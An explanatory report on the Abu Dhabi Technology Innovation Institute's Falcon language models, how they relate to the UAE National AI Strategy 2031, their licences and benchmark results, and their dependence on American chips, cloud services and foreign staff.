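# The Technology Innovation Institute's Falcon models and the UAE National AI Strategy 2031

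## The AI minister, the 2031 strategy and the institute that builds Falcon

Falcon is a family of AI models that the Technology Innovation Institute (TII), a research institute of the Abu Dhabi government, has released since 2023. Most are language models, which learn to predict what comes next in a text by training on very large amounts of it, and can then answer questions, summarise documents or write code. A model's parameters are the numbers that training adjusts to store what it learns, and their count is a rough measure of its size. TII has generally released Falcon models with "open weights", meaning that it publishes these numbers so that anyone can download a model, run it themselves and train it further, within the terms of its licence. Its latest models are small and specialised. Al Bayan's *معهد الابتكار التكنولوجي يطلق "فالكون إماراتي" ونماذج ذكاء اصطناعي عربية* (2026) describes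 three from October 2026: Falcon-Emirati, a language model with 7 billion parameters for the Emirati dialect of Arabic; Falcon-ASR, a model with 1.6 billion parameters that turns speech into text; and a light model that extracts Arabic text from images and documents.

The United Arab Emirates is a federation of seven emirates, of which Abu Dhabi is the largest. The federal government's National AI Strategy 2031 aims to make the country a leader in AI by that year. Abu Dhabi's own government set up the institute that builds Falcon about two years after the strategy. Officials now present Falcon as one of the strategy's results, although the formal connection is looser than that.

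### A minister for AI

On 19 October 2017, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, the UAE's prime minister and the ruler of Dubai, reshuffled the Cabinet and made Omar Sultan Al Olama, then 27, Minister of State for Artificial Intelligence. The prime minister said the aim was to become "the world's most prepared country for Artificial Intelligence" (Saudi Gazette, *Sheikh Mohammed reshuffles UAE Cabinet*, 2017). No other country had such a minister, according to the UAE Cabinet's official biography, *His Excellency Omar bin Sultan Al Olama*. The prime minister credited Al Olama with leading work on the state's AI strategy, which the government had announced earlier that week (U.S.-U.A.E. Business Council, *U.A.E. Prime Minister Announces Cabinet Reshuffle*).

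The minister's job is mainly to get AI into use. According to the UAE government's *Chief Artificial Intelligence Officer CAIO*, his duties include improving government performance by investing in AI tools and applying them in various sectors. His staff, the AI Office, brokers partnerships, helps other ministries adopt AI and runs training, but building models is not among these duties.

In July 2020, a few months into the pandemic, the prime minister added the digital economy and remote work to the post. The Dubai Media Office reported that he did so because he expected work in medicine, education and trade to change dramatically soon. The U.S.-U.A.E. Business Council (2020) interpreted the longer title as a wider remit. The World Economic Forum's *Omar Sultan Al Olama* describes the goal for the digital economy as doubling its contribution to non-oil GDP within a decade.

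### Launched in 2017, written in 2018, adopted in 2019

Sources disagree about when the strategy began because they are dating different things. In October 2017 the government launched a shorter programme, the "UAE Strategy for Artificial Intelligence", which was mostly about running the state more efficiently. The launch announcement, the UAE Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *His Highness Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid launches UAE Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* (2017), cited potential savings of up to 50% from less paperwork and simpler transactions, along with better prediction of traffic accidents. The programme covered nine sectors, which the UAE government's *UAE Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* lists as transport, health, space, renewable energy, water, technology, education, environment and traffic. It also had five themes, the first of which was to create a national AI council.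 The Cabinet formed that council in March 2018, according to LexisNexis' *The UAE at the Forefront of the National Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2031*.

The UAE government's *UAE National Strategy for Artificial Intelligence 2031* came later. It refers to a 2018 summer camp as already held, to courses for civil servants as due to start in the last quarter of that year, and to the 2019 World Government Summit as still being planned, so it was written in the second half of 2018, probably near the end. It also drops space and education from the chosen sectors and adds tourism and cybersecurity.

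The Cabinet adopted this version on 21 April 2019, according to the date on Dubai Protocol's *UAE Cabinet adopts National Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2031* (2019). Gulf News' *Cabinet clears 10-year artificial intelligence strategy* described the adoption as a launch, and its headline gave the strategy 10 years, though 2031 was 12 years away. The entry in the OECD's database of AI policies, *UAE National Strategy for AI* (2025), makes the opposite error by attaching the eight objectives of the later text to the October 2017 announcement.

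### What the government set out to do

In the strategy's executive summary, the goal is for the UAE to become "the world leader in AI by 2031", but in his foreword Al Olama writes of it becoming one of the leading nations. The UAE government also wrote that being a world leader "does not mean aiming for leadership across all technologies and sectors". The country would concentrate on fields where it had unusual assets or opportunities.

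Eight objectives follow, each with a handful of planned measures:

| Objective | Main measures planned |
|---|---|
| 1. Build a reputation as an AI destination | A "UAI" brand, with a seal of approval for safe and efficient AI |
| 2. Increase the UAE's competitive assets in priority sectors through deployment of AI | Public funding or brokering of pilot projects |
| 3. Develop a fertile ecosystem for AI | A start-up accelerator, incentives for foreign companies, help for UAE firms that sell abroad |
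| 4. Adopt AI across customer services to improve lives and government | A competition for ideas that address national problems, and a council to find uses for AI in government |
| 5. Attract and train talent for future jobs enabled by AI | Free public courses, extra training for 2,000 science and engineering graduates a year, AI training for all senior officials |
| 6. Bring world-leading research capability to work with target industries | A "virtual" national AI institute, visits by prominent researchers, an open library of papers |
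| 7. Provide the data and infrastructure that a test bed for AI needs | Shared government data in a standard format, held securely |
| 8. Ensure strong governance and effective regulation | A review of national rules on data, ethics and cybersecurity, plus work with other governments |

The five priority sectors are resources and energy, logistics and transport, tourism and hospitality, healthcare, and cybersecurity. The government justified these choices mostly by what the country already had. It was the world's fifth-largest oil exporter, and 60 million people a year passed through Dubai's airport, so an oil company or an airport was a good place to try out new systems. Healthcare was a small sector, but it had patient data from an unusually diverse population. The pilots include software to detect tuberculosis in X-rays and to manage baggage and boarding. A general-purpose language model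 could help with several of these tasks, but making AI models was not among the industries the government chose to improve.

The economic case rests on an estimate of AED 335 billion (about $91 billion) in extra output. Analysts took the national accounts for each industry, reviewed what the AI of the day could do there, and worked out how much more the industry would produce if it automated everything it could. Across all industries, the gain came to 26% of output. This figure is a ceiling, and the method, as the UAE government describes it, leaves out the cost of the systems and the time firms would need to install them. The calculation also has no target year, although the foreword places the sum, qualified by "up to", beside the 2031 goal.

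The same document includes a similar estimate from the consultancy PwC, which had projected that AI would add AED 353 billion, or 13.6%, to GDP by 2030. PwC worked from yearly growth in productivity, and the strategy calls the closeness of the two totals "almost a coincidence". The percentages differ because 335 billion is 26% of an economy of about AED 1.3 trillion, while 353 billion is 13.6% of one that PwC expected to be about twice that size. Neither estimate depends on who makes the technology. A port in Dubai that automated with American software would add as much to the total as one that used an Emirati system, so the estimates support using AI widely but have little bearing on whether the UAE should build its own.

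### Test bed first, exporter later

The strategy planned for the UAE to build AI, but only as a second step. The government first wanted to make the country known as a test bed by persuading international firms to run pilots there, opening up local data to them and using AI early in its own services. Foreign companies would bring technology and skills, and trained residents would pick them up. The UAE would then move from adopting AI to "building and exporting it". In his foreword, Al Olama expects new AI products to emerge "in the coming decade and beyond", with licensing and sales overseas.

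The order made sense given how little research the country had to build on. The UAE ranked 35th in the world for investment in research and development, and the strategy acknowledges that it had no strong academic tradition to supply world-class researchers. The strategy proposed a modest remedy. The "virtual" institute under objective 6 would link existing researchers, as Britain's Alan Turing Institute does, without the overheads of a new university, and visiting professors would fill some of the gaps. TII became something different and more expensive, roughly a large state laboratory that hires its own scientists and trains its own models.

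The document does not mention language models, which few people outside the research field had heard of in 2018. It also does not use the word "sovereign", now a standard term for AI that a state can build, run and control without depending on others. The infrastructure in objective 7 is data. The government noted that it had published 537 open datasets, compared with more than 10,000 in Canada, and planned to catch up. It made no plans for chips or large computing centres.

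Objective 3 comes closest to the later idea of sovereignty. According to the objective, a healthy set of local start-ups would produce AI suited to the UAE's market, "rather than being reliant on adapting imported ideas and products". That line could reasonably be cited as a root of Falcon, though its concern is whether foreign products suit local needs, and there is no mention of a supplier cutting the country off. The objective also offers foreign AI companies incentives to open offices in the UAE and share their technology. The local builders it describes are private firms, which could seek support from an existing AED 2 billion innovation fund.

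### Two governments

The federal government is responsible for the strategy. The OECD's entry, *UAE National Strategy for AI*, lists the AI Office as the body that developed and implements the plan, and records that nobody has evaluated it. Oversight went to the AI council, which includes representatives of every emirate. In June 2026 the prime minister merged the AI Office into a new Federal Authority for Artificial Intelligence and Data, headed by Al Olama. According to *New federal body to lead UAE's AI and digital government agenda* (Ata, 2026), the authority reports to the Cabinet, takes over advancing the AI strategy, and must align federal and local bodies.

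TII answers to Abu Dhabi through its parent, the Advanced Technology Research Council (ATRC). Sheikh Khalifa bin Zayed Al Nahyan, then both president of the UAE and ruler of Abu Dhabi, created ATRC in May 2020. He issued Law No. 14 of 2020 as ruler, according to ASPIRE, another arm of the council, and the law places ATRC under the Abu Dhabi Executive Council, the emirate's government. The chairman of the Executive Council appoints ATRC's board, as the state news agency WAM (2020) reported. ATRC describes its task as setting "the emirate's advanced technology priorities", though it also speaks of solving strategic problems for the UAE as a whole.

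TII does the applied research within that structure. It started work in the second half of 2020, and The National (2020) reported that scientists from around the world joined within two months of the first board meeting that August. Digital Watch's *Abu Dhabi unveils pioneering global centre for advanced technology research* lists the seven founding fields as quantum research, autonomous robotics, cryptography, advanced materials, digital security, directed energy and secure systems. AI was not a separate field, though some of the work, especially in robotics, would have used it. TII now has a research centre for AI and digital science, which developed Falcon.

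None of the documents discussed here gives Falcon a budget, a target or a reporting line under the 2031 strategy. The strategy's text could hardly have named TII or ATRC, since neither existed when the government wrote it. Its few numerical targets are for training those 2,000 graduates a year and every senior official. The OECD's entry, updated in December 2025, does not mention TII or Falcon. Neither does *Forging the Future of AI Together* (2024), a brochure from the UAE Embassy in Washington, though it credits the minister's office with supporting AI research under the strategy. The Arabic language model it features is Jais, from the Abu Dhabi company G42. That omission proves little, because the brochure was advertising partnerships with American firms and Jais had one. Al Bayan's *الابتكارات البحثية الإماراتية تعزز القدرات الوطنية في مجال الذكاء الاصطناعي* (2026), a long account of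 TII's AI work, covers Falcon, the training of researchers and a joint laboratory with the chipmaker Nvidia, but does not mention the 2031 plan.

TII also has looser connections to federal AI policy. Abu Dhabi has a seat on the federal AI council, and the strategy leaves room for local bodies to help carry it out. Faisal Al Bannai, who oversees TII for Abu Dhabi as ATRC's secretary-general, also advises the UAE's president on strategic research and advanced technology.

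## The official case: Falcon as proof that the UAE can build its own AI

The link between Falcon and the 2031 strategy comes mostly from officials' public statements. When TII announced the first Falcon model in March 2023, Ray O. Johnson, then its chief executive, promised the region "its own AI success stories, well-aligned with the UAE's National AI Strategy". In the same press release, TII advertised Falcon as an advance in the UAE's "sovereign capabilities in AI" (Technology Innovation Institute, 2023). Ebtesam Almazrouei, who led the project, connected it to a different plan, the economic programme "We the UAE 2031". "Well-aligned" is a modest claim, since many technical projects in Abu Dhabi fit the AI strategy.

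Al Olama, the AI minister, made a larger claim that September in an interview for Axios' *UAE wants to disrupt the AI superpowers*. He described Falcon as one result of two decades of planning and said he wanted the UAE to supply AI to countries that cannot develop it themselves. *The Falcon Series of Open Language Models* (Almazrouei, Alobeidli and colleagues, 2023) reports that TII began writing the software for Falcon in August 2022 and started training that December. The earlier planning can therefore only have been general, though it had provided an institute able to move that fast.

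By 2026 officials were talking more about control. In January Hakim Hacid, chief researcher at TII's AI centre, said in TII's *Big leap for UAE's homegrown AI* (2026) that test results for a new Arabic model showed the institute could "build sovereign AI capabilities that compete at the highest global levels". Najwa Aaraj, Johnson's successor, argued the same year in Computer Weekly's *UAE's TII challenges big tech dominance with open source Falcon AI models* that the UAE is "not just a consumer of frontier technologies". In October Al Bayan reported ATRC head Faisal Al Bannai as saying that having these abilities inside the country gave it real freedom to keep developing them and set its own priorities.

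These statements run together three claims that need different evidence:

- The UAE can build advanced models. Test scores can support or undermine this.
- The UAE can run its models without foreign permission. This depends on who controls the weights, the licence and the machines.
- The UAE is a producer of AI and not only a consumer. For this to mean much, other people have to use what it makes.

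A country can have one of these without the others. A ministry in Abu Dhabi could download an American or Chinese open model and run it in its own building, within the terms of the licence, and the UAE would still be a consumer. TII could also build an excellent model but depend on foreign machines to run it. Unlike downloading a foreign model, building Falcon leaves the UAE able to make the next one. TII has the data, code and experience, so as long as it also has the chips and staff, it does not have to wait for Meta or Alibaba to release something suitable. This is the best version of the official argument, and Al Bannai came closest to making it.

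### Why give the models away?

The UAE wants control over AI, yet it publishes its models. Hacid explains in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *How the UAE Is Building a Different Model of AI Power* that "openness is tied to a sovereign capability strategy". A government or company that has the weights can run the model on its own premises and keep its data there, and no supplier can switch the model off.

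TII could provide that benefit without open release by giving the weights to UAE ministries privately. It made the same argument about keeping data on the premises in its first press release, when it called the model "proprietary". Open release mostly adds outside users, who Hacid argues help to test and improve the models. In November 2026 he also told the state news agency, in remarks carried by Al Bayan, that publishing models, tests and research builds trust and attracts talent. Open weights also suit Al Olama's plan to supply other countries, because a foreign government may be more willing to run an Emirati model itself than to send its data to Abu Dhabi.

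How independent those users become depends on the licence, which TII has changed several times. When TII released Falcon 40B in May 2023, companies with revenue above $1 million had to pay royalties on commercial use, The Decoder reported. On 31 May, citing global demand for access, TII dropped the royalties and moved the model to Apache 2.0, a standard software licence (Technology Innovation Institute, *UAE's Falcon 40B is now Royalty Free*, 2023). Apache 2.0 allows anyone to use, change and sell the software without paying, and to use any patents the licence covers.

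For Falcon 180B, that September, TII wrote a stricter licence. Companies could build the model into their products for free, but anyone who wanted to offer the model itself as an online service had to apply to TII for permission. This mattered because few customers had the equipment to run so large a model themselves. The Technology Innovation Institute's *Falcon 2 11B TII License Version 1.0* (2024) dropped the hosting condition, as did the licences TII wrote later that year. These licences still require users who announce a model derived from Falcon to credit TII, and they require all users to follow an acceptable-use policy that TII can update "from time to time". The licence is perpetual and irrevocable, but use must comply with the current policy. A foreign ministry that builds on one of these models to avoid depending on an American supplier therefore accepts rules that an Abu Dhabi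 state body can rewrite. Falcon 40B, under Apache 2.0, has no such condition.

### Which objectives Falcon could serve

Falcon could plausibly contribute to four of the strategy's eight objectives. It best fits the first, which concerns reputation. A model at the top of an international ranking was probably better publicity than the planned "UAI" brand. Axios wrote that the release "surprised many".

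The evidence for objective 6, research, is also solid. Almazrouei and colleagues described how they trained the 2023 models, including ideas that did not work, and TII published a large extract of its training data. In *Adapting Falcon3-7B Language Model for Arabic*, Boussaha, Alyafeai and colleagues describe how to extend an existing model to a new language, an approach they recommend to start-ups and university labs with small budgets. However, the objective also calls for researchers to work with the priority industries, which publishing a paper on language models does not achieve by itself.

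TII's contribution to objective 3, a domestic AI industry, has mainly been offers of support. When it openly released Falcon 40B, it invited proposals from researchers and entrepreneurs, and ATRC's commercial arm, VentureOne, promised computing power to the best ones, according to the Abu Dhabi Media Office. This is close to the start-up support planned in the strategy. The Falcon Foundation, a non-profit meant to help adapt the models to particular industries, followed later. Computer Weekly's *Falcon and beyond* presents it as a way to reduce dependence on external suppliers. The number of firms that have built a business on Falcon would be better evidence than either announcement.

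The case for objective 4, better government services, still rests mostly on possible future uses. Hacid suggested in November 2026 that speech recognition combined with Falcon-Emirati could let people deal with government offices in their own dialect, aloud or in writing. Khaleej Times' *UAE-built Arabic AI model outperforms systems twice its size* lists similar possibilities, such as AI tutors that understand a pupil's dialect.

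### How good were the 2023 models?

The table gives the main results. Training data for language models is counted in tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

| Model | Parameters | Training data | Test and score | Rivals | Who ran the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 40B (2023) | 40 billion | 1 trillion tokens | MMLU, general knowledge: 57.0% | LLaMA 2 34B: 62.6% | TII; rival's score from Meta |
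| Falcon 180B (2023) | 180 billion | 3.5 trillion tokens | Open LLM Leaderboard average: 68.74 | LLaMA 2 70B: 67.35 | Hugging Face |
| Falcon-H1R 7B (January 2026) | 7 billion | 3.1 million examples, added to Falcon-H1 7B | AIME 2025, mathematics: 83.1% | GPT-OSS-20B: 84.4%; Qwen3-32B: 71.0% | TII |
| Falcon-H1 Arabic (January 2026) | 34 billion (largest version) | About 300 billion tokens | Open Arabic LLM Leaderboard tests: 75.36% | Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B, both lower | TII |
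| Falcon-Emirati (October 2026) | 7 billion | Emirati and standard Arabic texts, plus synthetic data | Alyah, Emirati dialect: 84.83% | Open Arabic and multilingual models, all lower | TII, on its own test |

Falcon 40B became known through the Open LLM Leaderboard, a ranking run by Hugging Face, the company that hosts most open models. The leaderboard gave each model the same four tests, including MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on many school and university subjects. In late May 2023 Falcon 40B was first, ahead of Meta's 65-billion-parameter LLaMA. Researchers soon objected. According to Analytics India Magazine, Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, questioned the promotion of Falcon over LLaMA, and another researcher, Yao Fu, then ran MMLU and found LLaMA ahead.

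Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* confirmed that LLaMA's MMLU score on the leaderboard was far below the one in Meta's paper. The problem was in how the leaderboard scored LLaMA. Hugging Face investigated with help from a member of the Falcon team and later corrected the scores. Falcon's first place, which TII had put in its press release, therefore depended partly on an error in a rival's score. The episode is not evidence of cheating, because TII did not run the leaderboard.

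In TII's own paper, Almazrouei and colleagues tested Falcon 180B on a set of difficult school science questions in two ways. It scored 63.7% when the prompt did not list the possible answers and the model simply rated how likely each one was, and 83.5% when the prompt listed them. Listing the answers lowered the smallest Falcon's score from 44.5% to 27.4%. Because the prompt format can change scores this much, a lead of a point or two between models from different developers may be weak evidence of which is better.

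Falcon 180B scored 68.74 on the open LLM leaderboard, ahead of LLaMA 2 at 67.35, according to KDnuggets' *Fasten Your Seatbelt* (2023). Its training used four times as much computing as LLaMA 2's, according to the launch announcement from the Technology Innovation Institute (TII, 2023). In TII's own tests, the model nearly matched the largest version of Google's PaLM 2, averaging 77.1 against 77.5. It was also just ahead of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on MMLU, at 70.6% to 70.0%, but GPT-4 scored 86.5%. On a programming test it solved 35.4% of the problems, compared with 48.1% for GPT-3.5 and 67.0% for GPT-4. Interconnects' *In defense of the open LLM leaderboard* attributes the weakness in programming to the small amount of code in the training data, and rates the model highly for conversation.

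Almazrouei and colleagues called Falcon 180B "one of the three best language models in the world". That description was generous given the model's programming scores, but not absurd. In September 2023, Falcon 180B led the main public ranking of open models and came close to one of Google's best models. At the time, the claim that the UAE could build advanced AI had good support.

### Smaller models, narrower tests

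TII then turned to smaller models. Falcon 2, in May 2024, had 11 billion parameters, and Falcon Mamba, that August, had 7 billion. Meanwhile, other developers were improving their large open models. When Hugging Face rebuilt its leaderboard around harder tests in June 2024, Alibaba's Qwen2 72B and Meta's Llama 3 70B led it, according to *Challenging Human-Level Models*.

The Technology Innovation Institute (TII) bases its 2026 language models on a design called Falcon-H1, which combines two ways of processing text. Attention, the standard method, lets a model look back at every earlier token, which takes a lot of computation in long documents. A "state-space" component called Mamba keeps a running summary instead, so its computation grows only in proportion to length. TII's *Introducing Falcon-H1-Arabic* (2026) reports that the two larger Arabic models can take in about 200,000 words at once.

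Falcon-H1R 7B is the best evidence of TII's current skill. *Falcon-H1R* (Chaabane, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) describes how an existing 7-billion-parameter Falcon was trained on long worked solutions, mainly in mathematics, that another model had generated. The researchers then used reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for correct answers. The model scored 36.3% on a set of olympiad-level problems, ten points above the next best of seven rivals, most of which were two to seven times its size. It came second in one programming test. It did less well on knowledge, placing fifth of eight on graduate-level science questions and sixth on a harder version of MMLU. Chaabane and colleagues call this a reasonable trade-off for a model built to reason.

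They also had the model attempt each problem up to 512 times, abandoned low-confidence attempts, and took a vote among the rest. This raised its score on the AIME 2025 mathematics contest from 83.1% to 96.7%. The method used 38% fewer tokens than a similar-sized DeepSeek model, but making hundreds of attempts at one problem uses up much of the computation that a small model saves.

H1R's test results were excellent in mathematics for its size, but they did not support Hacid's claim in January 2026 that the model proved compact models can deliver "frontier-level reasoning performance". The tests compared H1R with seven open models of between 8 and 47 billion parameters, none of which was among the leading models of the time.

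The publicity for Falcon-H1 Arabic has a similar problem. Khaleej Times wrote that the model understands Arabic "better than any other model on global benchmarks". The large models it beat, Llama 3.3 and Qwen2.5, were more than a year old, and the leaderboard compares open models, so it leaves out the closed systems that many Arabic speakers use. Khaleej Times also contrasted it with models adapted from English, although TII describes an almost equal mix of Arabic, English and multilingual training data. Still, beating models twice its size is an achievement, and running the tests with TII's software typically changed scores by less than a point.

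The models released since then do narrower jobs. Falcon Perception, from March 2026, has about 600 million parameters and finds and outlines objects in a picture from a written description. Its technical report, *Falcon Perception* (2026), claims results that compare well with the best systems. Computer Weekly's *UAE advances sovereign AI ambitions with launch of Falcon Perception* still treated it as a step in the national strategy. TII released Falcon-Emirati in October in response to models that recognised Emirati words but missed what the speaker meant. It scored 84.83% on *Alyah*, a test of everyday expressions, heritage and poetry that TII's own team designed. TII was well placed to write the first serious test of the dialect, but its lead there needs outside confirmation more than most results do because it designed the test itself.

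Khaleej Times wrote that Falcon models have "consistently ranked first in their categories since 2023", but those categories have narrowed from all open language models in 2023 to Arabic in January 2026 and one dialect of Arabic by October.

### Falcon's standing in late 2026

The strongest closed models now come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and the strongest open ones from Chinese companies. Falcon is far behind both groups in general ability. On a set of 47 hard tasks carried out step by step on a computer, Falcon-H1R completed about 5%, half the rate of OpenAI's small open model GPT-OSS-20B. The leading models now do such work routinely. Falcon's strengths are in small models and in Arabic, but it has rivals even within Abu Dhabi. Combs (2026), in *UAE's AI university introduces world's largest 'fully open' models*, reported on the K2 Horizon family in September, and Arafa (2026),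 in *Talking your language*, reported on the Arabic model Jais 3 a month later. K2 Horizon and Jais 3 support the claim that the UAE can build AI, but they also make that claim depend less on Falcon.

TII replies that it chose efficiency over size. Hacid said in January 2026 that TII had deliberately prioritized efficiency to make advanced reasoning more accessible. In November, Hacid said Falcon had shown that advanced AI does not necessarily need vast computing resources. "Our approach is about architectural innovation, not just bigger models," Aaraj told Computer Weekly.

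There is a good argument for Falcon's move to smaller models, based more on independence than on quality. According to the Technology Innovation Institute's *Falcon-180B* page, users need at least 400 gigabytes of memory to run the model at a reasonable speed, which means a rack of expensive chips. *A Review of Multi-Modal Large Language and Vision Models* (2024) puts the requirement for the original 7-billion-parameter Falcon at 15 gigabytes, within reach of a good desktop computer, and argues that the larger model's memory requirement defeated much of the purpose of releasing it openly. A hospital or ministry can keep a 7-billion-parameter model entirely on its own premises. The move to smaller models has made it easier to run Falcon without anyone's permission, but it has also weakened the evidence that the UAE can build AI at the level of the leading companies.

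The choice may well be deliberate, but it reverses TII's earlier view. In 2023 Almazrouei and colleagues wrote that methods which make the best use of more computing power "are ultimately the most effective", and they avoided state-space designs because these had usually not been proven at scale. Such designs are now central to Falcon. TII may have changed its mind because of the evidence, or it may have found the cost of competing on size too high; its public statements do not make clear which. Its results since 2023 show that it can train good small models, but not whether it could still build a large one that competes with the best.

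## The sceptical case: foreign chips, cloud services, staff and rival models

Sceptics can accept that TII trains good models and still doubt that these make the UAE independent, because the chips, the cloud services and many of the people come from abroad. To them, Falcon shows what Abu Dhabi can achieve with money and hired skill. In *Beyond Techwashing*, a 2024 essay for the AI Now Institute, Al Khatib called the openness of Falcon and Jais an illusion that could hide "a new monopoly fueled and funded by US corporate interests". The essay wrongly credits Falcon to G42, the company behind Jais. Its argument about corporate monopoly fits G42 better than a state laboratory like TII, but its point about American suppliers applies to both.

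### Rented American computers

TII trained the first Falcon models on computers rented from Amazon's cloud business, AWS. Almazrouei and colleagues report using 384 of Nvidia's A100 chips for Falcon 40B and up to 4,096 for Falcon 180B. They put the training computation at 2,800 petaflop-days for Falcon 40B and 43,500 for Falcon 180B. A petaflop-day is a day's output from a machine that does a million billion calculations a second.

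The same paper is good evidence of the team's skill. The connections between Amazon's machines were slow for this kind of work, so the team wrote its own software to divide the training among thousands of chips. It also found ways to save memory, which let it use a cheaper version of the A100. In the acknowledgements, the team thanks Amazon's staff for support that let it scale up to 4,096 chips.

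Later models followed a similar pattern. *Falcon2-11B Technical Report* (Malartic, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) describes 24 days of training on 1,024 A100s, then nearly three days on 1,280, before a final stage on higher-quality data. According to Google Cloud's *TII*, an undated customer story, the institute trains its open models, including the latest Falcon models, on Google's cloud. Amazon (2025) was still advertising Falcon as "trained on AWS infrastructure" in May of that year. Having two providers protects TII if one raises its prices or has a technical failure, but it offers much less protection against action by the US government, since both are American.

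TII replies that its models now need less hardware, and its *Falcon-H1* page advertises speed and performance "without the need for a bloated infrastructure". That is a good answer for people who run the models, but training them still takes a large cluster. TII's use of "sovereign" also allows for American technology. *Technology Innovation Institute Announces Falcon-H1 model availability as NVIDIA NIM* offers "Sovereign AI at Scale" through Nvidia's software for running models. A customer who uses it may gain control over its data but still depends on Nvidia.

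Most AI developers outside China depend on chips that American companies design, and many rent them, so it would be unfair to criticise the UAE alone for this. Almazrouei and colleagues chose AWS partly because it was cheap, so the rental does not show that Abu Dhabi was unable to buy its own machines. The more serious and more recent problem is that the UAE needs American permission to buy or rent the most advanced chips.

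### Who may have the chips

US export rules cover the sale of advanced chips to the UAE, their re-export from a third country and their transfer between users inside the UAE. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, decides who needs a licence and who gets one.

In May 2025 the US and UAE governments agreed to cooperate more closely on AI and planned a group of data centres in Abu Dhabi that would eventually draw 5 gigawatts of power. Hancock (2026), in *Gulf’s $AI Ambitions at Risk as Nvidia Turmoil Threatens UAE*, describes its centrepiece, Stargate UAE, as a 1-gigawatt computing cluster that G42 is developing with American companies, using Nvidia's GB300 chips. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department authorised exports of up to 35,000 GB300s to both G42 and the Saudi company Humain.

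BIS went further on 10 July 2026. The new rule, Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), keeps the licence requirement for advanced chips but exempts certain users:

| User in the UAE | Licence needed for advanced chips? |
|---|---|
| Government agencies, including the armed forces | No |
| G42 and its subsidiary Core42 | No, but the exemption expires on 6 April 2027 unless BIS acts |
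| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle, xAI and their subsidiaries | No |
| MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company | Yes, though BIS intends to review applications favourably |
| State-owned corporations, and contractors or grantees of government agencies | Yes, unless BIS approves them individually |

TII is not on the list. It can import chips without a licence if BIS considers it a government agency, but not if BIS considers it a state-owned corporation or a grantee of its parent council. The rule leaves this unclear, and a research institute that belongs to one emirate's government could plausibly be classified either way. TII could apply for approval, on which the Commerce Secretary must decide within 30 days. Stargate UAE does not solve the problem, because the project belongs to G42 and its partners, and more chips in Abu Dhabi will help Falcon only if TII gets to use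 them.

The terms for G42 are the best evidence for the sceptics. To keep their exemption without a fresh application, G42 and Core42 must "become U.S. companies" by April 2027. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026), a law firm's analysis, notes that BIS has not defined what that means. However BIS defines it, the condition is an odd one for a company at the centre of a national AI programme. G42 had already made a concession to secure American chips. Al Khatib recounts that in 2023 its chief executive announced a move away from Chinese hardware.

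Officials in Abu Dhabi can answer that the arrangement is working. The United States has loosened its controls and has reasons not to tighten them again. BIS justified the rule by citing the UAE's help against Iran and its investments in the United States, which BIS valued at over $1 trillion. Freifeld (2026), in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*, also noted that the rule could bring revenue to American technology firms. Combs (2026), in *AI plans 'have not changed' in Middle East despite Iran conflict*, reported that Nvidia's Ruth Berry said in October that the company's plans for the region had not changed despite the conflict.

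The politics were less settled by November. Members of Congress were trying to add several chip-control bills to the annual defence act, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had resigned, though the board brought him back within two weeks. While Huang was away, Hancock asked two analysts about the Gulf's position. Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute thought the existing deals were safe because they rest on agreements between governments. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment expected Nvidia to honour its contracts but to announce fewer new ones and pay more attention to compliance. Neither analyst discussed Falcon or predicted a cut-off. If Soliman is right, the UAE's supply is secure because of its relationship with Washington rather than because it has a supply of its own.

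### The people who trained Falcon

According to Almazrouei and colleagues, Baptiste Pannier and Daniel Hesslow wrote the software that spread the training of the 2023 models across Amazon's chips, and they ran the main training with Julien Launay. Launay also led the project with Ebtesam Almazrouei and Mérouane Debbah. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023), the companion paper on Falcon's training data, lists Launay, Pannier and Hesslow under LightOn, an AI company in Paris. So the people most directly responsible for the training run that made Falcon famous were working with a French firm, and TII later lost all three when they left to found another company, Adaptive ML.

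Author lists suggest that the team changed a lot after the 2023 paper. Of the 14 people who signed it, three also signed the Falcon 2 report in 2024, and only one, Ruxandra Cojocaru, is among the 27 who signed *Falcon-H1* (Zuo, Velikanov and colleagues, 2025). People can stay at an institute without signing a particular paper, so this is not an exact count of departures. The later team looks more stable, since eight people who signed the Falcon 2 report also worked on Falcon-H1.

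This evidence partly supports the official case. TII lost most of the original Falcon authors and still produced a new design, Falcon-H1, with good results, so its ability to build models did not depend on a few individuals. But the largest Falcon-H1 model has 34 billion parameters, and most of the researchers who had run training on 4,096 chips had left by then. Their departure is another reason to doubt that TII could quickly return to models of Falcon 180B's size.

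It is harder to judge how much expertise Emiratis have gained. Almazrouei, who is Emirati, was one of the project's three leaders, but the papers do not give authors' nationalities. A useful measure would be the number of Emiratis who have run a large training job themselves, a much narrower group than those who have taken an AI course.

Hiring from abroad was always part of the 2031 strategy, so a largely foreign team is consistent with it. The policy has brought results. Ata's *The UAE ranked among the world's top 10 for ChatGPT adoption* reports that the World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* placed the UAE first in the world for net inflows of leading AI authors and inventors, a sharp reversal of its average from 2011 to 2024. The World Bank partly credited long-term residence permits for AI specialists.

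Al Khatib is more critical of the conditions for workers. He cites a rise in the number of people working in AI or related fields from 30,000 to 120,000 in the two years to September 2023, but also points to restrictions on trade unions and speech, and to insecure residency in the wider workforce. Long-term permits should make AI specialists more secure than most foreign workers, but specialists can still leave for better offers, and their skills are in demand everywhere. American AI laboratories also rely heavily on immigrants, so foreign staff are a weakness mainly if TII cannot replace those who leave, and so far it has been able to.

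### Who uses Falcon?

The clearest early case of government use is TAMM, the platform people in Abu Dhabi use to deal with the emirate's government. On 30 November 2023, the Department of Government Enablement (2023) announced that TAMM would be the first organisation in the UAE to deploy Falcon. The models were meant to improve its automated conversations with users and help it learn from their feedback. The supplier was AI71, a company that TII's parent council had just launched to build products on Falcon.

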